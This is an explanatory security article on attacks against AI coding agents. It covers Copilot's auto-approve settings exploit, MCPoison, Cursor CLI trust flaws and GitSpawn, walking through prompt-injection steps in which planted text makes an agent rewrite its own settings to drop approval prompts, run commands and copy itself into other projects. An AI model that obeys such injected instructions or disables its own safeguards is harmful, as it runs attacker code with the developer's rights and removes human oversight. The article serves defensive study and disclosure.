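Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, noticed that Copilot's agent could create and change files in the open project without approval, and that the edits went to disk immediately. He then looked for a project setting that would make this dangerous. The Embrace The Red post *GitHub Copilot* describes `chat.tools.autoApprove`, which VS Code read from `.vscode/settings.json`. Setting it to `true` turned off every confirmation, including those for terminal commands and web access. Microsoft labelled the setting experimental, but the normal release included it on Windows, macOS and Linux.

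The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker leaves instructions in something the agent will read, such as a source file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The developer asks the agent about that material.
3. The model follows the instructions and adds the setting to the project's settings file. If the file or its folder doesn't exist, the agent creates it.
4. VS Code applies the new setting at once and stops asking for approval.
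5. The model calls its ordinary terminal tool, and VS Code runs the command.

Rehberger's command opened the calculator. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk each found the flaw independently. In Persistent Security's *Part III*, the instructions are in the README file of an otherwise clean project, and the developer only asks Copilot to review the code. The company reports that the attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini. Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable because models often refused the instructions. VS Code also typically warns about such characters.

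### A permission instead of a program

In CurXecute, Cursor ran a command that the attacker had put in the configuration file, whereas in the Copilot attack the file contains only a permission to run commands without approval. A reviewer who searched the file for suspicious programs would find none, because the command comes later, through the conversation. This also let Rehberger's instructions specify a different command for each operating system.

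Unless someone removes the line, later sessions in the same project also run without prompts, so a second injection or a mistake by the model can take effect without the developer's approval. If the developer commits the file, the setting can also reach colleagues, as a planted server entry can.

The attack removes the approval prompt for terminal commands, which would otherwise have helped. It would not trigger an approval prompt for new tool servers, because it doesn't start any. VS Code therefore had to ask the user earlier, either before the agent wrote the setting or before the setting took effect.

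VS Code could also be attacked through its tool server configuration. In late May 2025, a researcher at GitHub planted instructions in an issue that made the agent edit the user-scope settings file, replacing the launch details of an existing tool server with a command that opened the calculator. VS Code reloaded the configuration immediately, and the calculator opened before the researcher could review the edit. The interface offered "keep" and "undo" buttons, but "keep" had no effect because the edit was already saved to disk. GitHub attributes the problem to this automatic saving, which is deliberate because the agent often changes several files step by step.

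### Whether it could spread by itself

Persistent Security calls the flaw "wormable", meaning that an attack could copy itself from one project to the next. The company says the planted text also instructs the model to copy it into other files the model works on, where other developers' agents will read it. A company video shows an injection spreading from a Git submodule, a project embedded in another, to the main repository.

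Embrace The Red describes a simpler way to spread the attack. Once the attacker's program runs on the developer's machine, it can search for other Git projects, add the instructions and push the changes to the shared repositories. This seems more dependable, because an ordinary program does the copying and the model has to follow the instructions only at the start of each new infection.

An attack could plausibly work its way through one company's repositories, but probably not across the internet in minutes. Each new infection needs a developer to download the changed code and ask an agent about it, which developers do every day, but it also needs the model to follow the instructions. Persistent Security goes too far in comparing the threat to worms such as Code Red and SQL Slammer, which spread without any action by users. SQL Slammer could infect a vulnerable server with a single network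 packet. The day after disclosure, CISA judged that attackers could not readily automate exploitation, and it recorded no known attacks.

### The score and the missing version number

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, later replied that it was already tracking the problem, and promised a patch by August. The CVE record, GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), was published on 12 August and gives a severity score of 7.8. Microsoft judged the attack easy and possible without prior access, but classed it as local and requiring user action. It rated the flaw "Important" and exploitation "Less Likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025).

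In June 2026, the EPSS forecast for the Copilot flaw was about a 12% chance of exploitation within 30 days. That was higher than the forecasts for roughly 94% of scored flaws and far above those for Cursor's file-protection flaws. STAR Labs lists an EPSS figure of 2.6%, so the forecast has varied considerably.

The record lists one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, which both Rehberger and Persistent Security used in their demonstrations, so the record doesn't give VS Code users a safe version number. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft's August patches fixed the flaw, but GitHub said that confirmation for sensitive edits was available only in the preview edition of VS Code and would come soon to other editions.

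That protection reached ordinary users in version 1.104, released on 11 September according to the release notes, VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). From then on, the agent had to ask for approval before editing common system folders, dotfiles and anything outside the open project. The safest assumption is that 1.104 was the first version with the full set of protections.

Microsoft also renamed the setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and did not carry over existing values, so users who wanted to skip all approvals had to turn it on again. The first attempt to use it now produced a prominent warning. Microsoft said it made the change because people had enabled the setting without much thought, some because they wrongly believed that automatic terminal approval required it. The warning also helps against injection. It appears when the permission is about to take effect,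 so it can catch a change to the settings file that the edit check missed. But it appears only once, so it does not protect users who have already accepted it.

### Amp and Kiro

Rehberger described the same pattern in Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, a few days before publishing the Copilot report. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* dates the discovery to early July 2025, shortly after Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft.

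Amp kept its settings in the user's VS Code settings file, outside the project. Rehberger considers this a good approach in general, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. But Amp could also write elsewhere without approval, so an attacker could get it to add entries to either of two lists in that file. The agent could run terminal commands on the first list without asking, and it immediately launched any tool server added to the second. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on the second list with a comment in a small C program. When the developer asked Amp to explain the code, the agent added a server entry that opened the calculator.

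The command list names individual commands, but an attacker can make it as permissive as Copilot's setting by adding a wildcard that matches everything, or a shell such as `sh`, which will run any command passed to it. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days.

Amazon's editor Kiro had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Amazon had fixed it in version 0.1.42 by 5 August 2025. The flaw has no CVE number, so a company that tracks its software by CVE would have missed it. Rehberger had recommended asking the developer before writing files and moving the list of approved commands from the project to the user's profile. The Amp case supports making both changes, because a list in the user's profile is no safer if the agent can write there without asking.

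### Features older than the agents

In December 2025, Marzouk's IDEsaster research extended the argument from agent settings to the underlying code editors, also called integrated development environments (IDEs). Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in about six months, 24 of which had received CVE numbers. The Hacker News names eight affected products, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Copilot and Zed, and reports that several general attack chains worked against every AI editor Marzouk tested.

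Copilot's approval setting existed because of agents, so its designers could be expected to consider what an agent might do with it. Many other settings are much older. Marzouk argues that vendors mistakenly left the base editor out of their threat model (the attacks they plan for) because its features had been harmless for years.

In Cursor, for example, an agent could change the PHP path, which developers use to select the right PHP version. It could point the path to a different program without starting a tool server, changing an approval setting or calling a terminal tool. The agent could write that program itself, although on macOS and Linux the file must be marked as executable. Workspace Trust offers little protection because it is meant for strangers' repositories, and the developer may have trusted this folder long ago.

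One of the IDEsaster flaws, CVE-2025-64660, affected VS Code and involved the multi-folder workspace files that Cursor had also failed to protect. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* lists a severity score of 8.0, slightly above that of the original Copilot flaw. The gap may have remained because the September protection covered dotfiles, and workspace files normally aren't dotfiles.

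Newer features can cause similar trouble. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that each product had given its browser abilities that a normal browser would never allow a web page. The most serious consequence was data theft. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a single file could read a developer's whole disk through VS Code or Codex, and that neither had a patch at the time.

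Some agents could still disable their own safeguards more than a year after the Copilot fix. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* that malicious pages could get them to do so. Forever Security sells monitoring for such agents, as KIberblick points out, but it also documented the technical details.

### How VS Code treats these edits now

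VS Code still saves the agent's edits before the user reviews them. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes approval before an edit and review afterwards as separate steps. The setting `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove` controls the approval step by listing file patterns and whether the agent may edit matching files without asking.

Microsoft's example allows all edits except those to `.env` files and to JSON files in `.vscode` folders. That protects both `.vscode/settings.json` and the tool configuration file `.vscode/mcp.json`. On its own, the example would not protect `.mcp.json` in the project's main folder, which can also start tool servers. The defaults introduced in version 1.104 did cover that file, because it is a dotfile. A team that writes its own rules should include it.

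Whether the user gets a prompt also depends on how the agent makes the change:

| How the agent changes a sensitive file | Does VS Code ask first? |
|---|---|
| Edit tool, with the default "Manual permissions" | Yes, if a rule covers the file |
| Edit tool, with a saved approval for that exact file | Not necessarily |
| Edit tool, with "Allow all" or global auto-approval | Not necessarily |
| Edit tool, in a separate worktree | Not necessarily, as these sessions always use "Allow all" |
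| Terminal command | Only if the terminal rules require it |

A worktree is a second set of the project's working files, so a change there doesn't immediately alter the developer's main copy. It can still reach that copy later, when the developer merges the agent's work.

Terminal commands leave a larger gap. When VS Code detects that a terminal command writes to a file, by default it asks about the write only if the file is outside the project, and `.vscode/settings.json` is inside it. Other rules may still require approval, but Copilot can run a sandboxed command without any prompt, and that command could change the settings file if the sandbox allows writing to the project. Microsoft describes automatic terminal approval as a convenience, not a security boundary, and warns that obfuscated commands can evade its checks.

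For some permissions, Microsoft has a better safeguard than a prompt. In Copilot sessions on the user's own machine, approvals for terminal commands and web addresses follow the user-scope settings, and VS Code doesn't copy project settings into the session. If a manipulated agent or a malicious contributor added a rule to `.vscode/settings.json` that allows every terminal command, the session would not adopt it. To grant itself this permission, the agent would have to change the user's own settings, which are outside the project, and its edit tool normally can't do that without approval. This combines the two protections that Rehberger recommended for Kiro. An older way of running agents in VS Code, the "Local harness", still supports some approvals stored in the project, but Microsoft plans to remove it in February 2027.

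Tool-server entries in the project don't have this separation, because they are shared so that VS Code will use them. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* confirms that they inherit the folder's trust. In a project the developer already trusts, the prompt before the edit may therefore be the only time they are asked to approve a server the agent has added. If the agent makes the change through a terminal command, even that prompt may not appear.

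An entry can also turn on the optional sandbox for its server. VS Code then approves that server's tool calls without prompting the user, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. But the same entry lists the folders the server may write to and the internet domains it may contact, so whoever writes the entry decides how much the sandbox restricts the server.

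## MCPoison and approvals that outlive the configuration they were given for

A prompt before the agent edits a configuration file protects only the computer the agent is running on. If a colleague changes the same file and commits it, the edit reaches everyone else through version control, and the last chance to ask for their approval is when their own editors load the changed file. In July 2025 Cursor asked at that point, but only once per server, so an attacker could get a harmless command approved and then replace it. The security group Check Point Research named this flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136).

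### A new command under an approved name

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, wanted to know whether Cursor noticed when someone changed a configuration that the user had already approved. Cursor searched the project's `.cursor` folder every time a developer opened the project. When it found a server for the first time, it showed an approval prompt, which is more than it did for the user-scope entry in CurXecute. The attack went as follows:

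1. A contributor commits a tool configuration file with a harmless entry.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the approval prompt and accepts.
3. Cursor stores the approval under the entry's name.
4. The contributor changes the command and its arguments but keeps the name.
5. The colleague pulls the latest changes or reopens Cursor.
6. Cursor finds an approval for that name and runs the new command without a prompt.

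With a harmless command in place of the attacker's, the change in step 4 could look like this:

```diff
   "example": {
-    "command": "echo",
-    "args": ["ready"]
+    "command": "touch",
+    "args": ["/tmp/changed-after-approval"]
   }
```

`echo` only prints text, so the first version would fail to connect, which might make a careful colleague curious. A patient attacker could instead commit a useful, working server and wait until the team relies on it.

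In their demonstration, Charikov and colleagues switched to a script that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run further commands. Cursor started the server each time the project was opened, so the connection came back after every restart. Malware normally has to install something on the machine to survive a restart, but here a line in the repository was enough. Deleting suspicious programs from the computer would not have removed that line.

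The report gives the configuration path as `.cursor/rules/mcp.json`, but Cursor's documentation gives `.cursor/mcp.json`. Microsoft's VS Code configuration reference also uses the second path, for the feature that imports servers from Cursor. Charikov and colleagues say that Cursor processed any MCP-related file inside `.cursor`, so both paths may have worked at the time. The report's path may also be a mistake. The flaw is the same either way, but anyone searching an old repository for signs of an attack should check both paths.

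### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use". A program checks something once and relies on the result later, after the thing may have changed. In the classic example, a program with special rights checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it. An attacker swaps the file between the two steps, which often takes many attempts because the gap is so short.

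In MCPoison, the check was the colleague's approval and the use was the start of the server. Months could pass between them, so the attacker did not have to win a race. The attacker chose when to change the configuration, and every later session was another opportunity.

Cursor already checked its stored approvals each time it loaded the project, but it matched them by name. The colleague had approved a specific command, and the attacker changed that command while keeping the name. Checking more often would not have fixed this by itself. Cursor needed to compare the command it was about to run with the one the colleague had seen.

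Microsoft gives similar advice to companies that limit which tool servers their staff can use. The VS Code 1.145 notes of 4 November 2026, included in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, recommend rules that match a server's command or web address. A rule that matches the server's name relies on a label that the server's author chooses.

### The patch and the score

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggered an approval prompt, and the changed server could not start until the user accepted it. Users sometimes have to approve changes that make no difference, such as when a formatting tool rearranges the file, but Cursor doesn't need to distinguish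 harmless changes from harmful ones.

MITRE's CVE record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), explains how to swap the command. It appeared on 1 August, before Check Point published its report on 5 August. Users therefore had three days to install the update before the method became public, and the update's notes gave them no particular reason to hurry. According to Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

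The record lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. According to the record, an attacker needs either write access to a branch the victim uses, in a project with a server the victim has approved, or some way to write files on the victim's machine. A manipulated agent might be able to write those files. It could change a server the victim already trusted, and Cursor would not ask for approval again because the server's name would be the same.

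GitHub scored the flaw 7.2, but Intruder, a security company that tracks CVE records, lists 8.8 as the primary score. The scores differ only because GitHub rated the privileges an attacker needs as high, a level that CVSS reserves for something like an administrator's control. Commit rights may be that rare in a small open-source project, but in a company every developer on the team usually has them, so the higher score seems more appropriate there. Both scores are also based on the assumption that the victim doesn't have to do anything, although someone must approve the original server and open the project. If GitHub had counted that, its score would have been 6.8, which is medium severity.

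### The same pattern in three other agents

In February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their command-line agents also kept running project configuration after it had changed. All three confirmed the behaviour but closed the reports without treating it as a flaw.

| Product | Classification | Vendor's reasoning, as Mindgard reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Informative | Trust in a workspace covers its ongoing contents, and users should rely on pull requests and code review |
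| Codex CLI | Informational, P5 | The user had already trusted the repository, and repeated prompts would cause approval fatigue |
| Gemini CLI | Won't Fix, Intended Behavior | The user trusts the folder, whatever it later contains |

The closest case to MCPoison is in Claude Code. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user to approve each of the project's MCP servers as well as the folder, and Anthropic's documentation shows a server the user hasn't accepted yet as "Pending approval". Mindgard changed an approved server's command but kept its name, and the next session ran the new command without a prompt. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code, all through files that git tracks. Some ran commands, while others sent out data or planted instructions for the model.

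HostTracker, a website-monitoring company, explains in its guide to `.mcp.json` that Claude Code saves the user's approval decisions for each project, and that `claude mcp reset-project-choices` clears them so that the user can approve a changed server again. This helps users who have noticed the change, but the victim of this attack has not noticed it.

Codex CLI users make one decision where Claude Code users make two. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex reads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project. Mindgard found that once the user had done so, Codex loaded a changed `.codex/config.toml` the next time it started, without asking again. Codex already calculated a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI had much of what it needed to detect the change.

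Gemini CLI's first dialog at least lists the tool servers the project has at that time, but a later change to `.gemini/settings.json` produced no new dialog. Mindgard's test entry created an empty file and then kept running, which a tool server must do for the client to stay connected.

### Whether trust in a folder covers its future

Anthropic's argument is sound in practice. Developers who pull a colleague's changes usually go on to build the project and run its tests, and either step can execute whatever the colleague wrote. Anyone who can change `.mcp.json` can usually also change the scripts in `package.json`. Microsoft followed the same reasoning in its VS Code release notes, *December 2025 (version 1.108)*. When automatic terminal approval is on, Copilot's agent may run the scripts listed in a project's `package.json` without asking, because agents work only in folders the user has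 trusted.

A second approval for tool servers would therefore block only one of many attack paths. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows how easy it can be to find another, one that needs no tool server or hook. Claude Code runs `git` when it starts, to learn about the repository. The researchers used a project setting to change the folders the system searches for programs, so Claude Code ran a script named `git` from the project instead. The script wrote a line to a log and passed the request on to the real Git, so everything appeared to work normally.

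But a developer who runs the tests has decided to run the project's code, while someone who opens an agent may only want to read it. The difference matters most when the developer is reviewing another person's work. Developers often do this by switching their existing copy of the project to the contributor's branch, which replaces the files but keeps the same folder. If trust applies to the folder, it now covers the contributor's configuration too. In Codex CLI, as Mindgard and Datadog describe it, asking the agent to help with the review would start any tool server the contributor had added, running its command before anyone had reviewed it.

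Mindgard objects that the people behind a project change too. An approval the developer gave in January also covers changes made by someone who steals a colleague's access token in March or a contractor who joins in July. The developer can't limit trust to particular authors or to commits before a certain date. The trust dialog also doesn't explain that the answer applies to every future contributor, and Mindgard argues that it should if vendors intend this. This seems right, although a clearer dialog would mostly shift responsibility to developers, who would still have to accept if they needed the agent to work on the project.

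### Code review as the safeguard

Code review can catch a hostile configuration change, but the reviewer has to know what to look for. Mindgard gives the example of a pull request that touches forty files and changes a single word in `.mcp.json`, from `npx` to `bash`. A reviewer who doesn't know that the agent runs this word as a command has no reason to question the change. On GitHub, for example, a team can reduce this risk by requiring approval from named people for changes to its agent configuration files.

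Some changes never pass through a review. A stolen token may allow an attacker to push directly to a branch, and small projects often have no second person to review changes. Software on the developer's machine can also edit the files. Datadog Security Labs mention three malicious packages on npm, the main package registry for JavaScript, that installed a session-start hook for Claude Code. The hook ran each time the developer reopened the project. These packages could already run code, so the hook added little at first, but it let them run code again in later sessions. A prompt for the new hook would have given the developer a chance to notice it.

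For comparison, Mindgard points to GitHub Actions, which runs a repository's automated jobs. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, GitHub may hold back the jobs until a maintainer approves them, and it tells maintainers to look closely at changes to the workflow files. The comparison only partly supports Mindgard, because this approval guards against people without write access, while most of the attackers Mindgard describes have obtained write access or have had their change merged. The comparison fits reviewing a stranger's branch much better.

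Mindgard's last objection is that trust prompts exist because people can't inspect every file after every update. If a vendor shows such a prompt but relies on the user to read each later change, the user still has to do the work the prompt was supposed to save. The vendors could reply that the team should review each change once on behalf of everyone who pulls the code. That is reasonable in a company with strict reviews, but many developers who use these agents don't work in one.

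### Approval fatigue

OpenAI's main practical worry was that users who see too many prompts would approve them without reading them, which NVIDIA also warns about. Microsoft faced this problem long before coding agents. When VS Code introduced Workspace Trust in 2021, users complained about the large dialog that appeared for every new folder. Microsoft had first tried a quieter notification that delayed the question as long as possible.

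A developer may be prompted about several unfamiliar folders in a week, and about dozens of an agent's commands in an afternoon. Tool server entries change far less often, and Mindgard expects most users to see no prompts for them in an ordinary week. It offers no measurements, and the real number depends on the team. If a project fixes the exact version of each server, every upgrade changes an entry and triggers a prompt for each developer. With ten servers and monthly upgrades, each developer would see about ten prompts a month. This is a tolerable nuisance compared with the prompts for commands, and the client could combine several changes into one prompt.

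OpenAI also pointed out that several tools might each prompt the user about the same change, which can happen because Claude Code and VS Code both read `.mcp.json`. Mindgard accepts that the vendors would have to coordinate, but doesn't accept that this justifies leaving out the check. A developer who uses two agents on one project would answer two prompts for each change, which hardly alters the estimate.

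Changes to OpenAI's own product have since weakened the argument. Datadog Security Labs report that Codex 0.129.0 began storing a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition, except hooks that a company manages centrally. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. OpenAI evidently considers the extra prompts acceptable for hooks. Yet in August 2026 Codex still did not ask for a second review of tool servers in the same project. In Datadog's test, Codex started a project's server as soon as the researchers opened the trusted project, before they had typed anything.

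The difference has no obvious security reason. A hook and a local tool server both run a command from the repository with the user's rights, and both can do so at startup. Teams may change their servers more often than their hooks, but neither Mindgard's nor Datadog's account suggests that they do so often enough to justify the difference.

Codex has also reduced the danger without relying on prompts. Mindgard had warned that a project's configuration could set `notify`, which names a program for Codex to run when it has something to report, and could choose the service that receives the user's requests to the model. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex now ignores these settings in project files and shows a warning at startup. Users can still set them in their home directory. The list of ignored settings does not include the sandbox mode or the approval policy. Tool servers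 in project files can't easily be ignored, because teams put them there to share them.

### How VS Code gave up its confirmation

Mindgard's best evidence that repeat approval prompts were practical was that Cursor and VS Code both showed them when a server changed. VS Code no longer does this for servers in a project.

In June 2026, VS Code still showed its separate dialog for new and changed project servers. The dialog linked to the server's entry so the user could read the command before deciding. If the user refused, the server stayed off and the chat continued without its tools. VS Code skipped the dialog if the user started the server directly from the open `mcp.json` file, presumably because the command was already on the screen.

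By late November, Microsoft had replaced this rule with trust inherited from the folder. The command that resets trust in tool servers has no effect on project servers. Microsoft doesn't explain the change in its documentation or mention it in the release notes for version 1.145. In its security guidance for VS Code, Microsoft instead tells users to review the project's tool configuration files before they trust a repository, "including changes made by others". Anthropic took a similar position with Mindgard.

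VS Code can still ask again about servers from other sources, such as the user's own profile, when their configuration changes. That offers some protection if a manipulated agent rewrites a personal configuration file, as in CurXecute. But VS Code may prompt about a change to a file that normally only the developer edits, and accept a change to one that the whole team can edit. The opposite would be more useful against a repository attack. The rule may have come about because a server configured in a trusted folder can inherit the folder's trust, while one in a personal file has no folder to inherit it from.

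The setting `chat.mcp.autostart` isn't a reliable way around the problem. It controls which servers start when the user sends a chat message, but it doesn't stop Copilot sessions from starting servers that they manage themselves. Copilot's newer way of running agents, now the default, uses such sessions.

The table shows what each product does when someone changes the command of a project server that the user has already accepted.

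| Client | What the user accepts | Response to a changed command |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor before 1.3 | The server's name | Runs it |
| Cursor 1.3 | The exact configuration | Asks again |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | The folder and each server | Runs it |
| Gemini CLI, February 2026 | The folder | Runs it |
| VS Code, June 2026 | The server's configuration | Asks again, with one exception |
| Codex CLI, August 2026 | The folder | Runs it, but asks about changed hooks |
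| VS Code, late 2026 | The folder | Runs it |

Microsoft's change weakens the claim that the industry had settled on confirmation, but it doesn't show that confirmation was useless or that users had complained about it. Cursor's patch is the clearest example of a vendor treating the behaviour as a flaw. GitHub rated that flaw high severity, yet six months later three other vendors classified much the same sequence as intended or informative. A company that relies on CVE numbers to learn of such risks would have heard only about Cursor's.

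Developers who use the products that don't ask again can look at the changes themselves before they reach the working files. `git fetch` downloads new commits without applying them, and a second command then shows what they would alter in the usual configuration locations:

```sh
git fetch
git diff HEAD...@{upstream} -- .mcp.json .cursor .vscode .codex .gemini .claude
```

An empty result doesn't prove the update is safe, since an unchanged entry may start a script that has changed. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. That advice is harder to follow for a project the developer has worked on for months, because the agent often needs real credentials to be useful.

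## Repository commands that ran before the trust prompt in Cursor and other agents

Datadog Security Labs advise users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, which only helps if the client waits for the user's answer. Several clients ran repository commands before the user answered. Cursor had this fault in its editor in 2025, in its command-line agent in autumn 2025, and in a new feature of that agent in 2026. In September 2026, a security company reported a related fault in seven agents. Most of these attacks involved no prompt injection, and even a careful user had no chance to refuse.

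### A trust prompt that was off by default

Cursor inherited tasks from VS Code. A task is a saved command, usually for building or testing a project, and an entry in `.vscode/tasks.json` can tell the editor to run it whenever someone opens the folder. This one creates an empty file:

```json
{
  "version": "2.0.0",
  "tasks": [
    {
      "label": "example",
      "type": "shell",
      "command": "touch /tmp/folder-was-opened",
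      "runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
    }
  ]
}
```

VS Code doesn't run tasks set to start when a folder is opened until the user trusts the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)*, published on 10 September 2025, reported that Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust turned off. Opening a stranger's project just to look at the code therefore ran any such task without a prompt.

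The code Cursor was built on already included the Workspace Trust check, so Cursor could have closed the gap by changing a default, but it declined to. It told Oasis Security that users could turn the check on themselves, and promised updated security guidance. According to the security company SOCRadar, Cursor also explained that Workspace Trust disables AI-assisted coding and other key features. It advised people to enable it if security was their main concern, or to open suspicious repositories in a basic text editor.

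In VS Code, users lose these features only in folders they haven't trusted. If Cursor works the same way, its default spared users one prompt per new folder. The advice about text editors also depends on developers knowing that a repository is suspicious before they have looked at it. Oasis Security recommends turning on Workspace Trust and its startup prompt, and setting `task.allowAutomaticTasks` to `off`, which stops tasks from starting automatically. Teams can also search their repositories for task files that contain `folderOpen`.

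### Two project files in the command-line agent

Cursor's command-line agent, then in beta, had a similar fault with tool servers. If a repository contained a `.cursor/mcp.json`, the agent started the server defined in it as soon as the user opened the project, without warning. GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-64109, with a severity score of 8.8. Cursor's editor, by contrast, already asked before it started a server from the same file for the first time, as Check Point's work on MCPoison had shown that summer.

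CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw when its CVE record was published on 4 November 2025. In October 2026, EPSS estimated the probability of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.5%. Cursor fixed the flaw in build 2025.09.17-25b418f, which also fixed the agent's case-sensitivity bug.

The same build fixed CVE-2025-61592, which Assaf Levkovich of the security company JFrog discovered. According to GCVE (2025), the agent automatically loaded the project's copy of its settings file, `.cursor/cli.json`, which could override some of the user's global settings. JFrog's *Cursor CLI Untrusted Project RCE* (2025) describes an attack in which this file allowed shell commands and a rule file in the same repository contained instructions for the model to run a particular one.

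As in the Copilot flaw, the settings file contained a permission and the command came through the conversation, but here the repository supplied the permission, so the agent didn't have to write it. The model still had to follow the rule file, so the attack was less certain to work than one using a server that starts by itself. That was probably a small obstacle in 2025, when Liu and colleagues found that agents carried out most of the hostile instructions in rule files. This flaw has the same severity score as CVE-2025-64109.

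### Worktree setup in 2026

The error returned in a feature meant to limit what an agent can disturb. When Cursor's command-line agent works in a separate worktree, the worktree starts with only the files in version control, without installed libraries or build output. By default, the agent therefore runs a setup step first. In the editor, the commands for this step come from `.cursor/worktrees.json`. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agent not waiting for setup-worktree script*, includes a harmless example of the file, which lists shell commands that print a message, wait ten seconds and print another.

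Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security found that the command-line agent passed the contents of such a file to a shell before asking whether the user trusted the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that the agent didn't check the commands at all. Git tracked the file, so an ordinary clone included it.

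The setup step also ran without the sandbox. Cursor had hard-coded this, so the option that turns the sandbox on had no effect on the step. A worktree separates two sets of files but doesn't restrict the programs that run in it, so the repository's commands had full access to the user's account even when the user had asked for both a worktree and a sandbox.

Manifold reported the flaw on 20 July 2026, with a sample repository and a screen recording. On 23 July Cursor released build 2026.07.23-e383d2b, which runs the setup command only after the trust prompt. Six days later Cursor closed the report as "informative", meaning that it saw no security impact. Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

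According to Manifold, Cursor said it closed the report because an attack required the user to clone or open a repository that the attacker controlled, and because the report didn't demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust.

Manifold answered that cloning repositories is what the product is for, and that CVE-2025-64109 had the same precondition. The record for that flaw confirms this, describing a victim who clones the project and opens it, and the score of 8.8 already accounts for the required user action. Manifold argued that the command could do the same things in both flaws but was stored in a different file.

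Cursor's second reason is hard to reconcile with its own patch, which made the command run after the trust prompt. Perhaps Cursor meant that a command can't bypass the user's response to the prompt if it runs before the prompt appears. That may be technically correct, but it makes no difference to a user whose credentials the command has read.

Cursor published no advisory, and the fixed build doesn't appear in its July changelog. Manifold pointed out that Cursor had issued advisories for this pattern twice before, and that users of older builds learn from advisories that they need to update. Infosecurity Magazine asked Cursor about the closure and the missing advisory, but its article still included no reply at the end of August.

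After the patch, the setup commands still run outside the sandbox once the user trusts the repository, even if the sandbox is switched on. Users can prevent this with a documented option that skips the setup step, but then they have to prepare the worktree themselves.

Cursor was under some pressure to show fewer approval prompts. In *New /worktree command requires approval for setup steps*, a user of version 3.1.17 reported as a bug that commands such as package installs now needed manual approval. A reply in a related thread, *New /worktree waits for approval due to sandbox*, explained that the agent's shell was creating the worktree, so the setup script went through the sandbox's normal approvals. The team was moving this work into the application itself, which would remove the prompts.

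The users' complaint is reasonable for a project they work on every day. A client can ask once whether they trust the folder and then run the setup without further questions, roughly as the July build does for the command-line agent. But with fewer approvals later, it matters more that the trust prompt appears before any of the repository's commands run.

### A Git program inside the project

Clients also run Git in the background when a folder opens, to find out where the repository begins, which branch is active and which files have changed.

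In July 2026 Mindgard published details of a flaw in how Cursor finds Git on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when a project loaded, Cursor looked for Git in several places, including the project itself. If the repository's main folder contained a program with Git's filename, Cursor ran it to get the repository's location. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, thought it more likely that Cursor had told Windows to run `git` without specifying a folder than that it had searched the project deliberately.

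Mindgard reported this on 15 December 2025. When Mindgard published the details seven months later, Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory. Cursor could fix this by always running Git from the full path of a known installation folder, but even the genuine Git program can run a command specified in the repository.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Manifold published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven command-line agents: Claude Code (two findings), Codex, Cursor, goose, Alibaba's Qwen Code, xAI's Grok Build and Hermes Agent. Most of the findings use `core.fsmonitor`, a Git setting that speeds up work in large repositories by naming a program that tells Git which files have changed. Git accepts this setting from the repository's own configuration file, `.git/config`.

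An attack takes these steps:

1. A developer receives a project as a folder of files, including its `.git` directory, and starts an agent in it.
2. The client runs `git status` or a similar command in the background.
3. Git reads `.git/config` and finds the name of a program.
4. Git starts that program with the developer's rights.

The program the attacker chose can do anything the developer can. The model isn't involved and may not have received a message yet. An approval prompt wouldn't help much, since `git status` looks harmless. The agent's sandbox doesn't help either, because it confines the commands the model issues, and here the client itself started Git.

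The Hacker News reports that the program ran before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user had logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. In goose, it ran when the user started a code review.

The attack works only if the project arrives with its `.git` directory intact, for example in an archive, on a shared drive or USB stick, or through a synchronised folder. `git clone` downloads a repository's history and files but creates a new `.git/config` on the user's machine, so it doesn't copy the attacker's settings. Fetching and pulling don't copy them either. The ZIP files that GitHub generates for download also omit the `.git` directory.

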